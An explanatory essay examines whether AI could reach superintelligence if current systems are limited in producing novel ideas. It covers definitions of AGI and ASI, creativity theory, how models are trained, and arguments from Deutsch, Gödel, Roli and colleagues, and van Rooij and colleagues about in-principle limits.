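# Can AI reach superintelligence if current systems are limited in novelty?

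## What do "superintelligence" and "limits on novelty" mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, performing about as well as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Large AI companies openly work towards AGI, and some of their researchers now study what might come after it.

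People disagree about whether present methods can lead to superintelligence, and one of the main reasons for doubt is that current systems may be limited in novelty. Today's leading systems learn mostly from text, images and code that people made. Sceptics hold that such a system can quickly rearrange what people already know but cannot get far beyond it, so it would never outdo a whole field of researchers. Others reply that nothing in principle stops a machine from having new ideas and that the practical limits are shrinking. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things.

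### From Good's "ultraintelligent machine" to ASI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. His argument depends on novelty, since a machine that could only reproduce known designs would never start the explosion. Good did not credit computers with much novelty, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark that "man has the advantage in imagination".

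The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it more briefly as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field of interest. Under either definition, a machine with a vast memory but no capacity for new science would not be superintelligent.

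The 2014 book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Few people doubt that computers can be fast or that programs are easy to copy, so the worry about novelty is mainly about quality superintelligence. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, but a fast machine would need to produce novel ideas to invent a higher-quality one.

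Good and Bostrom compared the machine with individual people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, June 2026, later revised) sets a much higher bar. On virtually every kind of task, its ASI must reliably beat a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should work perhaps ten times faster. That group is about the size of an entire specialised research field.

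The experts in this comparison have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. People with better tools can do more, so without a fixed date the standard for "better than humans" would keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and hand the problem to it, but ten years with 2010 technology is too little to do that. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference. They set this test aside, partly because it might be even more demanding and partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete.

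Over ten years, a research field finds new methods and occasionally a new concept. An ASI would have to do at least as well. AGI is a much lower standard, which Genewein and colleagues place at roughly the median person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this by giving the same tests to a system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tests would cover ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and the measure would be the share of people the system outperforms on each. A system that matched experts in every area without surpassing them would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

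Some machines have been far better than any human at one task for years, but they are not superintelligent. AlphaGo defeated the world's best players at the board game Go. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and does so more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). But neither program can do the other's task or draft a contract. Genewein and colleagues don't count either as superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain. The two programs do show that human performance is not a natural ceiling on a particular task, but whether AI can surpass humans across a broad range of tasks is still an open question.

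### How developers make and run a current system

Nearly every leading AI system is built around a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how these networks work. A network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is called a weight. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better. Nobody writes the rules by hand. In a network for images, the early layers come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to whole objects such as faces.

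Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text or other data. Given "the capital of France is", for example, it should assign a high probability to "Paris". To predict well across a huge range of text, a model has to learn grammar, many facts, and common patterns of argument.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). Developers give the model tasks and adjust its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a checker, a program that automatically decides whether an answer is right or how good it is. In RL, the model learns which of its own attempts work instead of copying text.

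Once developers release the model, its weights mostly stay fixed. Conversations with users do not change them, and whatever the model picks up in a conversation lasts only as long as the text in front of it, unless another program saves notes. The weights stay fixed partly because benchmark results, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact file, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out, and an operator who alters the weights loses that certification. Researchers are looking for ways around this. *In-Cell Learning* proposes updates that leave the released file intact, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) deals with systems that learn from feedback in use while their weights stay frozen. This matters a good deal for the ASI comparison because a model with fixed weights, left to itself, does not keep learning as a research field does throughout its ten years.

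A fixed model can still do better on a problem by working on it longer. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model does when someone uses it, for instance to write out a long chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and keep the best one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from test-time compute and from training after pretraining, rather than from larger models alone.

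Developers also add software that gives the model tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code, and lets it act over many steps with little human oversight. A model set up this way is called an agent, and one agent may call on others. The phrase "current paradigm" refers to large neural networks that are pretrained on human data, then trained by reinforcement learning and run with extra computation, tools and agent software.

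People who argue about what "AI" can do often mean different parts of the system. For example, "language models cannot discover anything" might be true of a network giving one quick answer but false of the same network when it gets ten thousand attempts and a checker to test them. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole, because the parts are hard to separate and a score for the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. They admit a drawback, which is that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

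Ability is uneven in each of these parts. This is usually called jaggedness, meaning that a system is superhuman on some tasks and poor on others that look similar or easier. A single impressive or embarrassing result is therefore weak evidence of how the system will do on similar tasks.

### Three kinds of new idea

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden sorted new ideas by how they arise, and much writing on AI and creativity uses her scheme. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. One example in *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump, which linked two things people already knew about.

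Exploratory creativity means finding something nobody had noticed within what Boden calls a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives AlphaGo's "move 37" as an example. AlphaGo played the move in a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. It astonished professional players, although the rules of Go had always allowed it.

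Transformational creativity changes the space itself. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. If all organic molecules are basically open strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Kekulé dropped the requirement that the string be open and proposed the ring. This made aromatic chemistry possible, and chemists explored it for many years. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* compares the two kinds of creativity to driving. An explorer turns onto a small road already on the map, while a transformer re-routes the motorway.

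The AI debate mostly uses a coarser division, between recombination and concept formation. Recombination joins existing ideas in a new way, as with Harvey's pump. Concept formation adds an idea that existing ideas did not supply, and Kekulé's ring is the closest example. Move 37 doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Even Boden's finer scheme doesn't sharply separate exploration from transformation. Any change to the rules, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether a change is a transformation or only a tweak, which Boden counted as exploration. Two people can therefore agree on everything a machine did and still disagree about whether it formed a new concept.

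Boden also observed that most original work by professional scientists is exploratory. Even Crick and Watson, she wrote, spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare moments of transformation had created. A machine that could only explore might therefore do a large part of science, though perhaps not everything that a whole field achieves in ten years.

In 2009 she also thought combination was the hardest of the three for a computer, because no program had anything like an adult's store of concepts to combine. Transformation looked easier, since programs that make random changes to their own rules already existed, as she explained in a short essay for IAI, a website for philosophy and ideas. The hard part was telling which of the results were worth keeping. The lack of concepts is less of an obstacle for language models, which train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime,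 but judging results is still a problem wherever no checker exists.

### New to whom, and worth what?

Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her, even though Shakespeare had it first.

The same goes for models. Suppose a model works out a theorem that a mathematician proved in 1950 and that its training data did not contain. The theorem is new to the model but not to mathematics. The result is still valuable evidence about the model, because it shows the model reaching an idea that nobody had given it. However, training data are so vast that outsiders can seldom be sure what was in them, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues want tests to use private questions that no model has seen.

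An ASI would need to produce many ideas that are new to humanity and also correct or useful. Newness alone is easy to produce. A random string of ten thousand letters has almost certainly never existed before, but it is worthless. "Novelty without value results in arbitrary or incoherent ideas", according to *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), and value without novelty gives incremental or redundant results. Outside fields such as mathematics, where a checker can often settle correctness, experts may take years to agree on which ideas are both new and correct or useful.

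A task is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task. An arithmetic puzzle with unfamiliar names is not out-of-distribution, because the names don't affect the sum. A game of chess in which the knights move differently probably is, because habits from ordinary chess now lead to bad moves. Out-of-distribution performance and novelty often go together, but a model can show one without the other. It may find a new proof for a familiar kind of problem, or give an ordinary answer in a situation unlike anything in its data.

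### Three claims about what machines could do

"AI can reach superintelligence" may mean any of the following.

1. The in-principle claim: some machine could be superintelligent.
2. The extension claim: the current paradigm, extended, could produce one.
3. The scaling claim: today's systems, only scaled up, would become one.

Scaling up means using the same recipe with more data and computation and larger networks. Extending the paradigm allows additions to the recipe, such as models that keep learning while in use or large organised groups of agents. The border between an extension and a new paradigm is vague. For example, a model that rewrote its own weights every day might count as either.

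The scaling claim implies the other two, but they do not imply it, and much of the evidence about one claim does not bear on the others. If this year's best model fails a puzzle that children can solve, the failure may be evidence against the scaling claim, but it is not evidence against the in-principle claim. Similarly, an argument that the laws of physics permit superintelligent machines gives no reason to expect that a larger language model will produce one.

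Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that machine intelligence would level off at or near the human level, at least for groups of AI systems working together. But they say it is unclear whether today's paradigm can reach even AGI, with or without extensions. One possible obstacle they list is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data.

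Boden's view of computer jokes shows how a person can accept the first claim and reject the third. The best joke program she knew of, JAPE, filled in templates from a network of some 30,000 linked words and produced riddles of the kind found in Christmas crackers, such as one that calls a murderer with fibre a cereal killer. She argued that a subtler joke would take knowledge as rich as ours and equally subtle ways of making and judging links. She saw no obstacle in principle, because the human brain "doesn't do it by magic", but her advice was "don't hold your breath". Giving JAPE ten times as many words would only have produced more puns of the same kind. A researcher can take a similar view of science and today's language models. Brains are physical things that form new concepts, the researcher might reason, so some machine could do it too, but a model with ten times the data would only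 get better at handling the concepts people already have. That researcher could still accept or reject the extension claim, depending on whether they think trial and error, tools or learning in use would supply what scale does not.

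## Does anything in principle rule out machine superintelligence?

The in-principle claim is the least demanding of the three because it covers machines of any design, built at any date and at any cost. The usual argument for it starts from the human brain, which is made of ordinary matter and forms new concepts.

### From brains to machines

The argument has three premises:

1. Brains are physical systems, and they produce new ideas, including new concepts.
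2. A computer can in principle reproduce whatever a physical system does.
3. Human ability is not a natural maximum.

If brains are physical and computers can reproduce what physical things do, then some computer could have ideas as original as Kekulé's. And if human ability is not the upper limit, some computer could surpass it.

Few scientists dispute that brains are physical. Someone who believes that thought depends on an immaterial soul can dispute it, and the rest of the argument will not persuade them.

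The premise about computers goes back to 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other, given a description of it. An ordinary computer with enough memory can do the same. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, extended the idea to physical objects. In an abridged version of his essay "Creative blocks", published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, as finely as anyone likes, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. According to a passage of the full essay quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, this was only a guess until the 1980s, when Deutsch proved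 it with the quantum theory of computation.

Genewein and colleagues more cautiously call it a widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. A proof from the known laws of physics depends on those laws being correct, and physicists do not think they have the final ones.

Deutsch's statement also assumes that the computer has enough time and memory. An emulated brain that needed a million years for each thought would meet this condition but be useless. So the premise implies that a thinking program could exist, but not that it could run with practical amounts of time and memory. The brain offers some reassurance, since it is a physical system that does this kind of thinking in real time on about 20 watts.

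If the premise is false and brains rely on some process that no digital computer can copy, engineers could still try to build a device that uses the same process. It would be an unusual computer, but it would still be a machine, so machine superintelligence would remain possible in principle. The false premise would be a bigger problem for the current paradigm, which runs on digital chips.

The remaining premise, that intelligence can exceed the human level, is probably true. Human brains evolved to fit through a birth canal, run on whatever food was available and send signals through living cells. It would be a strange coincidence if the best possible thinker met all these constraints. AlphaGo and AlphaFold have already surpassed the best people on single tasks.

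Deutsch partly disagrees. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, the host questioned him about whether AIs will be smarter than humans. If Deutsch is right, no machine will have ideas that we could never understand, which would rule out the more exotic versions of Bostrom's quality superintelligence. It wouldn't rule out ASI, because the comparison is with what a large group of experts can do in ten years, and a machine could outperform them by reaching in one year an explanation that would have taken people fifty.

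### What digital minds can do that people cannot

Even a program no cleverer than a good human researcher would have advantages that no human has. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers improve. A digital system can take in and produce information very quickly, and today's language models can already read several books in seconds. More hardware can speed up its internal processing, and its working memory can be far larger than ours. It can move from one computer to another. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause the copies or restore them from a backup. Copies can also share experience directly. If a thousand copies of a network each work on different problems, their operators can average the resulting weight changes and apply them to all thousand.

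Training each human scientist takes more than twenty years, while copying a trained model takes only as long as copying a file. But a hundred thousand copies of one researcher may not be as good as a hundred thousand different researchers, because identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. Learning from shared records also has a limit, which Genewein and colleagues note in passing. A system that learns to make decisions from recordings of another system's actions may not find out what causes what, as it would by acting itself.

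One of these advantages, fast communication, might be a handicap for forming concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people think in rich abstractions because they communicate so slowly. People can take in and pass on far less information than their brains process, so they have to compress the world into a few good ideas and build detailed models of one another. A machine with a fast connection can send all the data, so it may never need such abstractions and therefore never learn to make them. Models trained on human text seem to handle human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough to overcome the problem.

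### Limits on every mind

A superintelligent machine would still face physical limits. Information cannot travel faster than light, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections between its cells, and if each passed on a hundred signals a second, the total would be 10¹⁶ signals a second. This comparison is very rough, because a signal is not the same as an erased bit, but it suggests that the physical limits are far above what the brain does.

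Some of the limits that Genewein and colleagues list are more mundane. A drug trial takes as long as the patients' bodies take to respond, unless someone can simulate those bodies accurately enough. Building things takes time and materials. Instruments have finite precision, and reasoning can't recover a fact that nobody measured.

Logic sets limits too. The best-known example is the halting problem, the task of determining, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite of H's answer, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about that program, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right. Problems like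 this, which no program can solve in every case, are called undecidable.

Other problems are solvable but take too long. In computational complexity theory, a problem is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If the time doubles with each added item, 10 items take about a thousand steps and 100 items take about 10³⁰. These results usually concern the worst case and exact answers. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although no known method quickly finds the perfect route for every possible map. Still, some problems are hard in practice, and cryptographers rely on this. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in denying that complexity theory puts any practical bound on AI or human abilities. It argues that the theory's results mostly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without end. The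 limits of complexity, physics and logic apply to people as well, and none of them falls at the level of human experts. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether any particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

### A scale for intelligence and the agent at the top of it

If there is room above the human level, it would help to know how far up the scale goes. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a way to define it. Their measure is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could generate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

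Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a world with a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sum runs over every computable environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

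Hutter also described the agent that gets the highest possible score, called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in. Simple hypotheses start with more weight, and AIXI adjusts the weights by the rules of probability as observations come in. Suppose it has seen 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Infinitely many programs print those digits first, but "keep alternating" is much shorter than "alternate for six digits and then print the digits of pi", so AIXI strongly expects a 0 next. It picks the actions with the highest expected reward over all the remaining hypotheses. It explores without any special instruction, because learning which environment it is in usually leads to more reward later.

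Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to argue that the theory of intelligence has no natural stopping point near the human level. They argue that the scale of intelligence is continuous, and that known methods approximate AIXI and improve with more computation. They also note that pretraining a large network to predict text can be seen as a rough version of the prediction half of AIXI. They take this as some reason to think the current paradigm could advance a long way, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

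AIXI shows less than this might suggest, mainly because nobody can build it. It is incomputable, meaning no program can carry it out on any computer, however fast. Weighing every hypothesis would require working out what every possible program eventually does, which the halting problem rules out. The simplest approximations need enormous increases in computation for small gains. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't enough by itself to build a modern engine. AIXI's score is also an average over all computable worlds, and a more specialised program may do better on the tasks people care about.

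AIXI also differs from a real machine in that it never has to form a new concept, because every computable hypothesis is on its list from the start. The list includes Kekulé's benzene ring and every other scientific theory that a program can express. AIXI's equivalent of having a new idea is giving more weight to a hypothesis already on the list. A real machine can't keep an infinite list, so it has to find the promising hypotheses, and sceptics doubt that current systems can do this.

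Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* assumes that a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity can be computed efficiently, and uses this to construct a predictor that can extrapolate a sequence from any unknown random process. The predictor's running time grows only as a power of the time the process itself takes. Most computer scientists doubt the assumption, because modern cryptography depends on problems of this sort being hard, so a fast learner for everything is unlikely. People aren't fast learners of everything either, so a superintelligence would only have to be better than people at learning what actually turns up in our world.

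### Deutsch: possible, but by another route

Deutsch's essay is unusual because he is certain that machines can be creative but scorns the methods meant to make them so. In the version that the Oxford Martin School published, he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades. He blamed researchers for the philosophical mistake of thinking that learning turns experience, rewards and punishments into ideas, and he compared this to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

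Deutsch's alternative comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. On Popper's account, people develop scientific theories by noticing a problem, guessing at an explanation and then looking for errors in it, rather than by deriving theories from data. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, again treats theories as bold conjectures that evidence can only test. By creativity he means this ability to guess explanations. According to a passage of the full essay quoted in the forum discussion *Creative blocks*, nobody can specify the ability in the way that programmers specify everything else a program does. Still, he thought it plausible that only a single idea was missing, though it would be one of the best ever. Humans have the ability and apes do not, he argued, so the recipe for it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

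The argument that AGI is possible rests on physics and doesn't need Popper, so a reader can accept it and doubt the rest. Deutsch's evidence against existing methods is dated, since he was writing in 2012, before large language models. Genewein and colleagues mention, among the achievements of current AI, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, for a case where an outside force acts on the fluid. The method Deutsch supports by quoting Popper, "trial and the elimination of error", also sounds much like reinforcement learning with a checker.

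Deutsch answers that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to a summary of one of his talks, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and AI*. More recently he has emphasized choosing what to work on. Human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", he says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Most current systems don't choose what to work on. In reinforcement learning, for example, people usually choose the problems and write the checker. But that isn't a reason to think no program could choose its own problems, and Deutsch doesn't claim it is.

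### Gödel's theorem

Other writers claim that machines face a barrier that people do not. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they rely on, such as problems that no program can solve, problems that take too long and functions that no system can learn from examples. Each argument raises the questions of whether it would also rule out human creativity and whether it applies to all machines or only to one way of building them.

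The oldest of these arguments relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem covers any set of axioms and rules that a computer could check, that is strong enough for arithmetic and that never leads to a contradiction. For any such set, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this statement". If the axioms proved it, they would prove something false, so they don't prove it, and it is therefore true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994 argued that human minds are not machines, because for any machine that follows such axioms and rules, there is a statement that it cannot prove but that a human mathematician can see to be true. *Against Professional Philosophy's Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism (2025)*, an essay on a philosophy website, restates this argument.

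The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician must also know that the axioms are consistent. People are confident of this for simple systems, but nobody could tell whether a system as complicated as a human mind, written out as axioms, was consistent. People also contradict themselves and make mistakes, and the theorem does not apply to a reasoner that sometimes asserts false things. Language models make mistakes too, so there is no reason to treat them as consistent sets of axioms either.

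The argument also has little to do with new ideas. If brains are computable, Gödel's limit applies to mathematicians too, yet they still invent concepts. Human creativity escapes the limit only if humans do something that no computer can. Penrose accepted this and suggested that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics, possibly connected with quantum measurement. Deutsch wrote that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation don't find this a plausible source of the brain's abilities. If Penrose were right, digital computers would fall short, but a machine that used the new physics might not.

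### New uses for an engine block

A more recent argument, from biology, directly addresses novelty. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) bases it on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. For example, a step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry.

Their main example is an engine block, which is made for a car but can also be used as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack with bottles in the cylinder bores, or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one use from another. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works only by deduction from the categories its programmers gave it, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine those categories in a vast number of ways, but it cannot find a use that they did not already contain. They argue that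 organisms can, because organisms maintain and repair themselves. Some things are therefore good or bad for an organism, which gives it goals and a point of view.

They consider a robot that has to open coconuts using only an engine block. Moving about at random, it may bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it would also need a way to tell that "hard and sharp" matters and "moved to the left" does not. If the task takes several steps and none of them looks like progress until the last, the robot has nothing to guide it and can reach the goal only by luck.

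Roli and colleagues also respond to objections. They concede that a neural network finds patterns nobody programmed, but argue that people still choose the data and the measure of success. Similarly, they argue that a chess program may surprise its makers, but its moves follow from its code and inputs.

Roli and colleagues' argument is weakest in what it counts as part of a program's starting assumptions. Imagine a program that simulates the block and the coconut as solid objects with shapes, weights and breaking points, but contains no mention of nutcrackers. If the program tries thousands of ways to move the two objects, some will smash the coconut on a corner, and it can keep those. Roli and colleagues could reply that this use was already implicit in the simulation. But in that sense, every idea a person has is implicit in the laws of physics and the state of their brain and surroundings,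 apart from whatever is due to chance, and a program can use chance too. Like programs, people can't list all of an object's uses in advance, but they still find new ones.

The robot's difficulty is real, but it comes from the amount of search required. With ten possible actions at each step, a five-step solution is one of 100,000 sequences, and a fifteen-step solution is one of 10¹⁵. A person avoids most of that search by knowing that hard, sharp things tend to break brittle ones. A robot that had learned this from experience or text could avoid it too. The affordance argument doesn't establish how far such learned hints reach beyond what people already know, which depends on the training data.

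On goals, Roli and colleagues hold that an AI agent's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that nothing in them comes from the history of the agent's own organisation. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objected that a language model's weights are such a history, and that the phrase is an obscure way to say "memory". This answers the claim about inputs but not the whole argument, because Roli and colleagues mean an organisation that maintains itself, which a file of weights does not do. Their argument still leaves open whether finding new ideas requires self-maintenance. Researchers can make discoveries even when a funding body has chosen the problem for them.

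The group does have to judge which questions along the way are worth asking, and this is where the objection is strongest against current systems. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) makes agency the central difference between living and algorithmic systems. He was still defending that difference in July 2026 on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*), where he discussed the ability to judge which problems are relevant.

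The argument exempts human creativity by claiming that organisms do things no Turing machine can compute, which denies the premise about computers in the argument from brains. Roli and colleagues infer from the limits they assign to algorithms that such behaviours must exist, but they give no example that a simulation of an organism would provably fail to reproduce. They also allow that robots made from living cells might escape these limits. If they are right, the extension claim is false, but some machine could still be superintelligent.

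Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the complexity of the brain. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques and do not rule out other kinds of theory. Requiring a perfect model of the brain also sets the standard higher than necessary, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain.

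### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most technical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a human-like machine is possible in principle. Their theorem is meant to show that nobody can build one in practice by training it on data about human behaviour.

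Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program no longer than some limit K, and they assume that a suitable program exists.

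They also set the standard for success very low. Write *s* for a situation, B for the set of possible behaviours and B_s for the behaviours that would be human-like in *s*. The program A that Dr. Ingenia finds has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where *n* measures the size of the situations. The fraction is the success rate of pure guessing. If there are four possible behaviours and one is human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success does not shrink faster than that either.

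The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that is already known to be hard:

1. In the hard problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which.
2. This problem is intractable, by a result of Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nearly all computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution.
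3. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it the labelled strings, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
4. Test the program that comes out on fresh examples. Repeat the whole procedure a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

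The procedure would be fast and give the right answer with high probability. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system made in the near future will differ from people in an enormous number of situations. They call such systems "decoys" and say they seem humanlike because they haven't been tested rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the step where the labelled strings go into the learning method. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on strings unrelated to humans, so there is no contradiction if it fails on them. The proof does establish that no fast method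 learns every pattern that looks learnable, which researchers have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection for testing image recognition. The same reasoning would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would also imply that learning to tell whether an image is darker or brighter than average grey is intractable, although this is trivial.

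Real data are easier to learn from because they have structure. Natural images are made up of edges, surfaces and objects, and a record of human chess moves reflects the rules of chess. Learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others, and a bias that fits the data can make an otherwise infeasible search manageable. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Some parts of human behaviour are hard to learn. For instance, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but failing at that would tell us little about intelligence. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and the question remains open mathematically.

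If the theorem applied to real human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn. A child also learns from examples of what people do, and within a few years behaves like a person far more often than chance would predict. Being born with a brain suited to the task would not explain the difference, because that is an inductive bias, and Dr. Ingenia was free to use any method, including one with the same bias.

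Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) outlines related proofs that the scientific task of inferring how a mind works from data on its behaviour is also intractable, or uncomputable if the explanation can be any length. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that nobody can automate the explanation of minds, and they recommend slow, careful theorising instead. If people can make progress that way, then worst-case intractability does not prevent progress.

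The theorem also concerns copying human behaviour from examples, which is a narrower goal than superintelligence. A machine could outperform human experts at mathematics or chemistry while behaving nothing like a person, and it could learn to do so through experiments or through trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Dr. Ingenia's task provides only records of what people did, with no experiments and no way to check answers.

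## Does learning from human data confine a model to what people already know?

Like Dr. Ingenia, who had only records of what people did, a model in pretraining has little except what people wrote. Sceptics infer that such a model can at best reproduce what people already know. They argue that the best predictor of a text is a copy of whatever produced it, that processing data cannot add information, and that a model only fills the gaps between its examples. All three arguments concern learning from a fixed body of data, so they apply less directly to reinforcement learning, where a checker supplies evidence that nobody wrote down.

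### The perfect predictor

A model's loss in pretraining is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that gave "Paris" 90% has a loss of about 0.15 bits, and a model that gave it 1% has a loss of about 6.6 bits. Write Q for the true probabilities with which each continuation occurs. The average loss is then

average loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the text, which no model can reduce. D(Q‖P) measures how far the model's probabilities, P, are from the true ones, Q. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals Q, so the best possible model writes exactly as people do, including their mistakes. If 30% of the people who complete a certain sentence get it wrong, that model also gets it wrong 30% of the time.

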